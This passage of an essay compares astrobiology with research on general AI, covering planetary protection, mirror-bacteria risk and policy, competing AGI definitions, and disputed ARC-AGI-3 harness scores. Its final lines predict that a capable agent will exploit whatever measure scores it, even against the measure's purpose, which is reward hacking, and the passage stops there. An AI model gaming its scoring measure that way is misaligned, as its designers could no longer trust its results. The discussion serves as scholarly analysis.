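No one has observed a Martian microbe, but international law has included precautions against extraterrestrial contamination since 1967. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" caused by extraterrestrial material. The treaty does not specify how to do this. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes guidelines that space agencies generally follow. These measures are called planetary protection.

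When Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA isolated the astronauts until three weeks after they had left the lunar surface. In Houston, technicians exposed mice, quail, cockroaches and plants to lunar material and watched for signs of disease. Few scientists expected any, because the Moon has no air and no liquid water on its surface. The quarantine was also incomplete, because the recovery team opened the capsule while it floated in the Pacific, and a lunar microbe in the cabin could have escaped into the sea. NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14, by which time three crews had landed and nobody had found anything alive.

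The rules for Mars are stricter, because Mars once had lakes and may still have water underground. Samples have to travel in a sealed container, and no uncontained Martian material may reach the Earth's environment. Scientists must keep the samples in a high-security laboratory until they have sterilised them or tested them for hazards. In 2012 a European panel recommended that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres wide, which is smaller than any known virus, be kept below one in a million. China has also joined the treaty, so Article IX covers the rock Tianwen-3 is due to bring back as well as any NASA brings back.

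Planetary protection also covers microbes travelling the other way. Here the contaminant is familiar, and the unseen organisms are Martian ones that it might harm or that scientists might confuse with it. Under the COSPAR guidelines, a lander that isn't searching for life may carry up to 300,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores. If $N$ microbes are on board, the expected number that end up growing on Mars is

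$$N \times p_{\text{release}} \times p_{\text{survival}} \times p_{\text{growth}}.$$

The answer depends almost entirely on the three probabilities, which people have had to guess. If each were one in a thousand, 300,000 spores would give a chance of about one in 3,300. If each were one in a hundred, the chance would be about 26%.

*NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) contains NASA's call for outside experts to revise these numbers. The team had from September to November 2026 to reassess the probabilities of release, survival and growth using more than 60 years of data about Mars. It was also to evaluate cleaning practices that date from Viking. Its task concerned contamination of Mars, not samples brought back to Earth.

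### Critics of planetary protection

Some critics think the rules are excessive. The engineer Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society, argues that Martian rocks have been falling on Earth for billions of years without doing harm. He adds that a Martian microbe couldn't make us ill because pathogens evolve along with their hosts, which is why people don't catch Dutch elm disease.

The argument from meteorites is reassuring but not conclusive. The Martian meteorites in collections spent roughly 700,000 to 20 million years in space, which few microbes could survive. A few rocks must have arrived much faster, but a sealed tube of mud from an ancient lake bed would expose microbes to less harsh conditions than any of those rocks did.

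Zubrin's point that pathogens are adapted to their hosts is right about most diseases, but a microbe doesn't need to be adapted to a host that can't fight back. Common moulds from soil and compost, which did not evolve to infect people, kill patients with weak immune systems.

In "The overprotection of Mars" (2013), Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch made a similar case against the rules for outgoing spacecraft. Microbes from Earth have probably reached Mars already, on meteorites or earlier landers. The two argued that it is too late to keep these microbes out if they can live there, and unnecessary if they can't. The rules also make missions that look for life more expensive. But microbes may have reached only some parts of Mars, and a dirty drill could produce a false discovery even if nothing on it could grow there.

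The critics' strongest argument is about cost. But a mistake with Martian samples might be irreversible, and a laboratory can study a contained sample almost as well as an uncontained one. The critics would have been right much sooner about the Moon.

### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium would build its proteins from right-handed amino acids and its DNA from left-handed sugars, the reverse of known life, and its other handed molecules would be reversed too. None exists, and nobody can make one yet. It would teach us little as a second example of life, because it would be an ordinary bacterium in reverse.

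A mirror organism could also be extremely dangerous. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) that nobody should create one. The group of 38 included Lenski and Venter. Some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most were sceptical at first that the risk was serious.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they may not recognise mirror-image versions of those molecules. Scientists have made mirror proteins and tested how immune systems respond to them. The proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells normally display to one another, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies.

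They infer from this that a whole mirror cell might cause an infection. Bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it barely responded to mirror bacteria, they could multiply, perhaps without any special adaptation to their host. Zubrin's argument about pathogens does not cover this case. Because many kinds of animals, and perhaps plants, recognize bacteria in similar ways, one strain might infect a very wide range of species.

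A similar inference applies outside the body. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror cell, because they need a cell's machinery to reproduce and could not use a mirrored version. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most natural antibiotics might not work on it. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, since many nutrients are handed, but ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that are not, so a mirror bacterium might too.

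Finally, Adamala and colleagues argue that nobody could undo a release of mirror bacteria. People might develop mirror antibiotics or resistant crops, but they couldn't treat every forest and ocean. Making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories wouldn't be enough, because the bacteria might evolve to live without it or somebody might remove the safeguard. Adamala and colleagues see little benefit to weigh against these risks, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without a mirror organism.

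They say they can't rule out that mirror life would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, though they don't claim that disaster is likely. They also say they would change their minds if compelling evidence showed mirror life to be safe.

### Doubts about the danger

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. Participants disagreed about how, and how quickly, an immune system would respond to a mirror cell. They also asked whether such cells could compete for food in the wild and whether predators would leave them alone. Some right-handed amino acids occur in nature, so organisms have some experience dealing with them. One participant, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Another, Romy Chakraborty, thought it was too early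 to identify ways to reduce the risk.

According to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules could hide it from the immune system but also hamper some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Adamala and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a bacterium growing unchecked in the blood would not need to enter cells, though nobody has observed a mirror bacterium growing in anything.

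These doubts lower the probability of a catastrophe without making it negligible. Most of them can be investigated safely. For example, researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Adamala and colleagues recommend this kind of research, which might show that they are wrong. A harmless natural mirror microbe would also be good evidence against their warning. Known life has no way to reverse all its molecules at once, so such a microbe would need a separate origin, like the shadow biosphere that Cleland imagines.

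### From a warning to a funding ban

A 1992 letter in *Science* had already warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life", as Smith (2025) noted in *Opening remarks*, to the Washington workshop. Little happened for three decades, but things moved faster after the 2024 article. In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two researchers who had co-written the article said in Think Global Health that year that, as far as their team knew, all work aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

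Governments have been slower to act. A March 2026 brief, listed among the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications*, called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July the United States released a policy against funding dangerous research on pathogens. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed a footnote that adds the creation of mirror organisms to the prohibited work. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

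A funding ban does not cover privately funded work, which the government could control only if Congress passed a law. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported in September that no government had passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it.

### When waiting is the mistake

Usually it makes sense to wait for evidence of harm before restricting something. Let $p$ be the probability that a feared organism would cause a disaster if nobody took precautions, $L$ the loss if it did, and $c$ the cost of preventing it now. Let $q$ be the chance that, if the danger is real, people get a clear warning while they can still prevent the disaster. Ignoring the small expected cost of acting later, it is better to act now if

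$$p(1-q)L > c.$$

Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1% and would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution. With no chance of a warning, the expected loss from waiting is ten times the cost of the precaution. With a 95% chance of a warning, the expected loss is half that cost, so waiting is better. The two choices are equal when the chance of a warning is 90%. An observed instance matters in this calculation only if it would come early enough to act on.

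The first mirror bacteria anyone creates could cause a disaster. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend starting early on laws and treaties because these take so long. According to Homeland Security Newswire, which summarised the report under the same title, they think there are few reliable early warning signs, or in other words that $q$ is low. Some participants in the Washington workshop hoped to raise $q$ by agreeing on technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. If this worked, governments could leave more research unrestricted until someone approached a milestone.

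The inequality is easy to misuse. Anyone can make $L$ enormous by imagining a bad enough disaster, and then even a tiny $p$ seems to justify any precaution. The value of $p$ therefore needs support that doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. For mirror bacteria, that support comes from experiments on mirror proteins and a good understanding of how viruses and immune systems work. For lunar microbes there was almost no such support, so a few weeks of quarantine was about as much precaution as could be justified.

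## What would count as an instance of general AI

Chemists could confirm that someone had made a mirror bacterium by checking the handedness of its molecules, but general AI has no specification to check against. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 and again in September that it had been achieved. After the first announcement, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that no one could agree on what the term meant.

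### Counting the examples

Human beings are the only example that nearly everyone accepts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls them "the only existing example of general intelligence". All people count as one example because they inherited the same kind of brain. Chimpanzees and dogs have brains built on the same plan. Octopuses are a more independent case, since the last ancestor they shared with us lived over 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at most. They can open jars and find their way through mazes, but nobody thinks they have the breadth of human ability, so they may be a second example of intelligence but not of general intelligence.

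Some researchers think present AI systems are a second example of general intelligence, after humans. If so, they are not an independent example, because large language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. A model that solves a problem in steps may do so because any intelligence would have to, or because the people it learned from did. Craig Venter's synthetic cell had a similar limitation as a second example of life, since it began with the membrane and machinery of an existing bacterium. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself, owes much less to human examples, but it can only play board games.

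General intelligence has one agreed example, humans, and a disputed second. No system is agreed to be superhuman across nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaZero is superhuman, but only at chess, shogi and Go.

### One kind or several abilities

Cleland asks whether life is a natural kind that still lacks a theory, and the same question applies to intelligence. There is some evidence that a single thing underlies intelligence in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to a general factor, now called *g*. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it somewhat surprising that people arguing about general intelligence in machines have largely ignored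 this research.

But *g* describes how people differ from one another. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but arms and legs are still separate limbs. Abilities that occur together in people can also occur separately in machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Metabolism and evolution, which occur together in life on Earth, might likewise occur separately on another planet.

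Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies which found that many of these models' abilities rise with the amount of computation used in training. This could mean that the models have a single underlying ability, or that more computation improves many separate abilities at once. If systems built in unrelated ways all developed the same cluster of abilities, that would be better evidence that intelligence is a single kind of thing, like water, rather than different things that share a name, like the two minerals called jade.

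### A formula that covers every agent

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs and machines. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they treat every task as an exchange in which the agent sends actions and the environment sends back observations and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

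The agent's score in an environment $\mu$ is the total reward it can expect there, written $V_\mu^\pi$ for an agent $\pi$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The measure is a weighted sum of the agent's scores in every environment whose rules a computer could calculate (the set $E$). An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that needs 20 bits counts for about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

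The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. They think an intelligent agent should expect the simple pattern, and the weights give higher scores to agents that do. Breadth also raises an agent's score, because a chess program that fails at everything else scores in only a tiny part of the sum.

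Nobody can calculate this sum exactly. It has infinitely many terms, but the more basic obstacle is $K$. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run for a very long time before producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. They built a prototype that approximates the measure and used the prototype to compare several learning programs.

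$K$ also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a contrived choice of language can make a very poor agent score close to the maximum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The environments an agent meets are not guaranteed to be the simple ones.

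Even if these problems disappeared, the formula would only rank agents. It has no threshold above which an agent counts as general.

### Human yardsticks

Most definitions of general AI set a threshold by comparing machines with people. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels that combine breadth with performance. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" system the top 10%, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each level can apply to a narrow task or to a wide range of them. They classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", the lowest general level, and as competent at a few narrow tasks such as short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports only the rating for narrow tasks and concludes that they found no genuine AGI, so people still disagree about what counts as AGI even when they use these levels.

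Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these into ten abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

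| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

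The total depends on adding the ten scores. Multiplying them would have given GPT-5 zero, because it could not store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. They acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

Some people would also fail to meet the definition if general intelligence requires a score of 100%. In 1953 surgeons treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed parts of his brain, and for the rest of his life he could form almost no new conscious memories. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could hardly have got more than about 90% on this scale. A blind professor would lose most of the marks for visual processing. Both are counterexamples of the same sort as the sterile mule. Hendrycks and colleagues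 concede that a perfect score describes somebody "highly proficient" in every area, which many educated adults are not. A perfect score works better as a sufficient condition. A machine that scored 100% would have most of what people mean by general intelligence, but one that scored 85% might have it too.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging claims about AGI, praises this approach for specifying exactly whom the machine must match. It also criticizes the definition for not stating whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies.

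### Scholars who say it already exists

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current AI systems have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that no single test has a sharp threshold, but say we can recognise clear cases without one, as we do with people and calculators. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

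Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, explains that they arrange the evidence in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

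The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments on Daily Nous that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent. His example is a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. With 30 symbols and conversations of 1,000 characters, it would need about $30^{1000}$, or $10^{1477}$, entries. The observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody could build the table, but Maudlin's point is conceptual. The table would provide a sensible reply every time without being intelligent, so how a system produces its answers matters. He thinks we can infer intelligence from behaviour in people partly because we know they work roughly as we do.

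That shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, which Chen and his colleagues could accept, since they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than proof. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this evidence is poor, because developers increasingly train systems on the tests themselves or on very similar material. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. They also cite an experiment in which language models and people often gave news sources the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. They say that AGI, in its original meaning, requires robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

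Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed an inconsistency in the *Nature* article. It defines general AI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, yet it calls the objection that language models have no bodies an anthropocentric bias. A definition based on human tasks is already anthropocentric, so its supporters can't consistently dismiss a human ability for that reason alone. They would have to show that controlling a body is not a cognitive task.

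Some critics would rather drop the question. *Turing cycles* (2026) disputes some details of the *Nature* argument but objects more to the question it asks, and criticises its shift from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long disliked the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at recognising faces and bad at multiplying large numbers. On his view nothing is generally intelligent, not even humans, the agreed example. Chen and his colleagues mention a view like this and set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. It is less radical than it sounds, because a machine could still be "about as broad as a human" even if human abilities are a mixed collection, though the category would then be only a convention, as "hurricane" is.

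### GPT-6 Astra and the test that changed with the software

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It supported this claim partly with ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

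*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two main scores. They were obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

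The software made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 percentage points above its best standard score. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much Sol improved when it could retain its reasoning.

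Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for ranking models, because every model gets the same one. There is a good case for using the other harness to compare Astra with people, since the human players kept their train of thought between moves. Hendrycks and colleagues might call that harness a "capability contortion", in which a long record of recent events makes up for the lack of real long-term memory. But people with failing memories rely on notebooks, and some philosophers count the notebook as part of the person's mind.

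ARC Prize reports that Astra, in OpenAI's setup, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Before the test's launch, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

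The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the three who answered the *Nature* article, also disputed that Astra was AGI. When Huang announced on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But in a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote of the model that several reports suggested "a genuine advance".

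Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, since he co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but relied in this dispute on ten requirements from a bet. Some of those requirements seem closer to superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable as it applies to the bet, but it does not show that Astra meets that definition.

The table shows roughly how well Astra meets each definition. OpenAI's charter is a statement of principles the company published in 2018.

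| Definition | What it requires | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and his colleagues | Expert performance in many fields | Passes, since they think earlier models did |
| Morris and her colleagues | A chosen level of human performance on a wide range of tasks | Passes at the lowest level; higher levels need broader tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks for ten abilities | Not settled, since the games test only some of them |
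| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Good evidence within these games, none for most other skills |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not settled by games |
| Legg and Hutter | No threshold | No verdict |

OpenAI has also used the definition "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". An expert interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* asked smarter than which humans, at what, and with which tools. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the tools used.

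Strands Agents' later *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 using the company's own harness. The model's official result was 30.16%. The higher figure is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its 99.9% should say the same of Claude Opus 5, which nobody greeted as AGI. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* says that no score on such tests, even 100%, could show that a system is AGI. It compares using a bad measure of intelligence to measuring happiness by counting smiles.

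### A search modelled on SETI

In an essay in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik argue that their field should borrow from SETI's search for alien signals. They propose that researchers first define what they are looking for, then measure it, have experts verify any candidate, and follow an agreed protocol if it is confirmed.

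SETI researchers mostly look for narrowband radio signals, which are confined to a tiny range of frequencies, because natural sources spread their energy more widely. When they find a candidate, they check whether it repeats and whether other observatories can detect it. In 2019 an Australian telescope picked up a narrowband signal while pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Researchers later found similar signals at related frequencies when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human technology. Under SETI's protocols, scientists should verify a signal before announcing it and share the data.

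To identify AGI, researchers would first agree on what "general" and "intelligence" mean, with help from psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields. They would then test several abilities, such as creative problem-solving and rapid learning, because one test is not enough. An international protocol would cover openness, safety and ethical questions, including whether such a system has rights.

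Begoli and Sadovnik admit that the analogy is limited. People would build AGI, probably gradually, so detecting it might take years or decades, while a signal from space could arrive without warning. They also accept that tests designed for humans rest on assumptions that may not hold for machines. A system might do very well on an IQ test but be unable to do much simpler things, or it might have abilities that no existing test measures.

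SETI's way of defining its target is harder to borrow for AI than it may seem, because SETI researchers never agreed on what intelligence is. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (DeMarines, 2026) reports that a 2018 committee defined it, for SETI's purposes, as the capacity to engineer technology that astronomers can detect. That definition works for SETI because a narrowband transmitter would be a momentous discovery whatever its builders were like, but AI has no equivalent signal. DeMarines adds that researchers still have no agreed measure of intelligence as a physical phenomenon, and that the largest astrobiology conference of 2026 had 23 sessions on biosignatures and none on intelligence.

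Another difference is that AI developers know the tests and compete for high scores, whereas stars don't change their radio emissions in response to what astronomers look for. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on material almost identical to the test, and recommend rephrasing the questions to detect this. Verification would therefore have to include a search for other explanations of a high score, including ones nobody has thought of yet. In the early 1900s, for example, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. A commission found no trickery, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst later discovered that the horse was watching for tiny movements his questioners didn't know they were making.

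AI researchers have a great advantage over SETI researchers because they can run the same system again with one condition changed, as ARC Prize did with its two harnesses. The protocol may be the most useful part of the proposal because researchers can use it without a perfect definition. In September 2026, the company selling the model announced the AGI era on the day it launched it. Under a protocol like SETI's, outsiders would have checked the claim before the announcement.

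### Minds that human tests could miss

A test could fail a system that is generally intelligent, as well as pass one that isn't. In *Astrobiology in Philosophy or Philosophy in Astrobiology?* (2024), Šekrst introduced the term "conceptual speciesism" for using the human point of view as the standard for everything else. In her 2026 chapter, she applies it to searching for life with Earth's biochemistry as a template and to testing machines with exams designed for people, both of which can produce false negatives.

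Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more readily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights would underestimate their ability to learn. A machine might similarly have a strength that none of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities covers.

Whether this counts against a definition depends on what the definition is for. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to define human-level AI, so a mind that lacked human abilities would be outside their subject, and excluding it would not be a mistake. Šekrst's objection is stronger against anyone who measures intelligence in general by human abilities. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids most of that bias, but nobody can calculate it, and nearly all the tests that people can run are based on human intelligence, the one example they know.

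## Whether the defence of astrobiology covers research on future AI

If people can't agree that any general AI exists, research on it is in much the same position as exobiology was in 1964, when Simpson complained that the field had yet to show its subject matter was real. The reply to Simpson can be turned into an argument about AI:

1. A field without a confirmed object is legitimate if its researchers have reason to think the object possible, produce results along the way that people can check, and change their claims when the evidence changes.
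2. Astrobiology meets these conditions.
3. Research on general and superhuman AI meets them too.
4. So research on general and superhuman AI is legitimate.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Astrobiology supports premise 1 as an example of a field that meets the conditions and that most scientists accept. Šekrst has compared AI research with the search for life, as have Begoli and Sadovnik, but this argument is not theirs. The comparisons with astrobiology that follow are also not theirs, except where an author is named.

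Premise 3 is the doubtful one, because "research on future AI" covers experiments on present systems, mathematics about idealised agents, and forecasts of catastrophe, and these don't all meet the conditions equally well.

### Whether the object is possible

Human beings show that matter can be generally intelligent, but not that a computer can be. Similarly, life on Earth doesn't show that silicon-based life is possible.

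Still, it is easier to generalise from brains to computers than from carbon-based life to silicon-based life. Cleland thinks that what an organism does depends on what it is made of. Most of what people mean by intelligence seems to depend less on the material. A proof found by a program is as valid as one found by a person, and a chess program that beats a grandmaster has really won. Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question, since the usual definitions of general AI don't require consciousness. Scholars who think today's language models are already generally intelligent would say that those models show this part of the condition is met.

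Nobody has an example of superhuman AI, so the case that it is possible has to be theoretical. The human brain is unlikely to be the upper limit of intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts, it has to fit through the birth canal, and its nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that anyone who can make one powerful artificial mind can make a million, each running a thousand times faster (Nielsen, 2025, *ASI existential risk*). At that speed, a year's thinking takes less than nine hours, so a machine of ordinary human ability would be superhuman at any task limited by thinking time. Its speed would help much less with running a clinical trial, or with having an idea that no amount of extra time would produce.

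Even the critics mostly accept this condition. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, point out that AI researchers are far from agreeing that superintelligence is possible, yet they allow that its emergence is scientifically possible and that it could even cause human extinction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls a runaway growth of machine intelligence "an elegant theoretical possibility" but objects that nobody has seen one.

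### Evolution as evidence about difficulty

Human-level AI could be possible and still be far out of reach. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that it is within reach because evolution, which can't plan ahead, produced human intelligence. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would need by counting neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ in total. Other animals might raise that to 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of these nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per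 second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years or so, and at that rate they would take about a century to reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, such as selection for better immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

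In the other, vaguer version, the problem can't be that hard if a blind process solved it, so clever people should be able to solve it too, by whatever method they choose.

Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. But the selection effect from the debate about the origin of life applies here too. Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

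How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you find that your room number is 10 or lower. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Heads and tails start out equally likely, but your low number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a low number after heads and only one person in a hundred does after tails. Under the self-indication assumption, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your low number cancels that advantage, so the odds end up even.

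The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Brewer and colleagues rejected a similar rule because it let a prisoner learn about distant planets without leaving her cell, and the self-indication assumption is no more attractive here.

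Under the self-sampling assumption, our own existence is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so Shulman and Bostrom look for facts that our existence didn't guarantee. The best of these are clever animals outside our own line of descent. Without any training, for example, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved even if crows and octopuses were stupid, so the cleverness of these animals suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to tool use is not extremely hard. But crows, octopuses and humans all inherited neurons from the same worm-like ancestor, and if neurons evolved only once, evolving them could have required any amount of luck.

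Carter's hard steps should be spread out over billions of years, so it is unlikely that more than one of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The evolution of humans from an ape-like ancestor therefore probably didn't require a long series of improbable events, though it could have included one very improbable event.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but don't refute it, which seems right for the premise they examined. They also acknowledge that the argument needs separate support for the claim that what was manageable for evolution is manageable for engineers. The argument doesn't help with superhuman AI, because evolution never produced superhuman intelligence. It is also partly out of date. The language models of the 2020s learned from vast amounts of human writing, which evolution didn't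 have, and such systems now provide the best evidence about how hard general AI is to build.

### A prediction about scores

Researchers on future AI need claims that people can test before that AI exists, just as astronomers could test claims about the proposed planet Vulcan. One such claim is that a capable agent will exploit whatever measure its designers use to score it, even when doing so defeats the measure's purpose.

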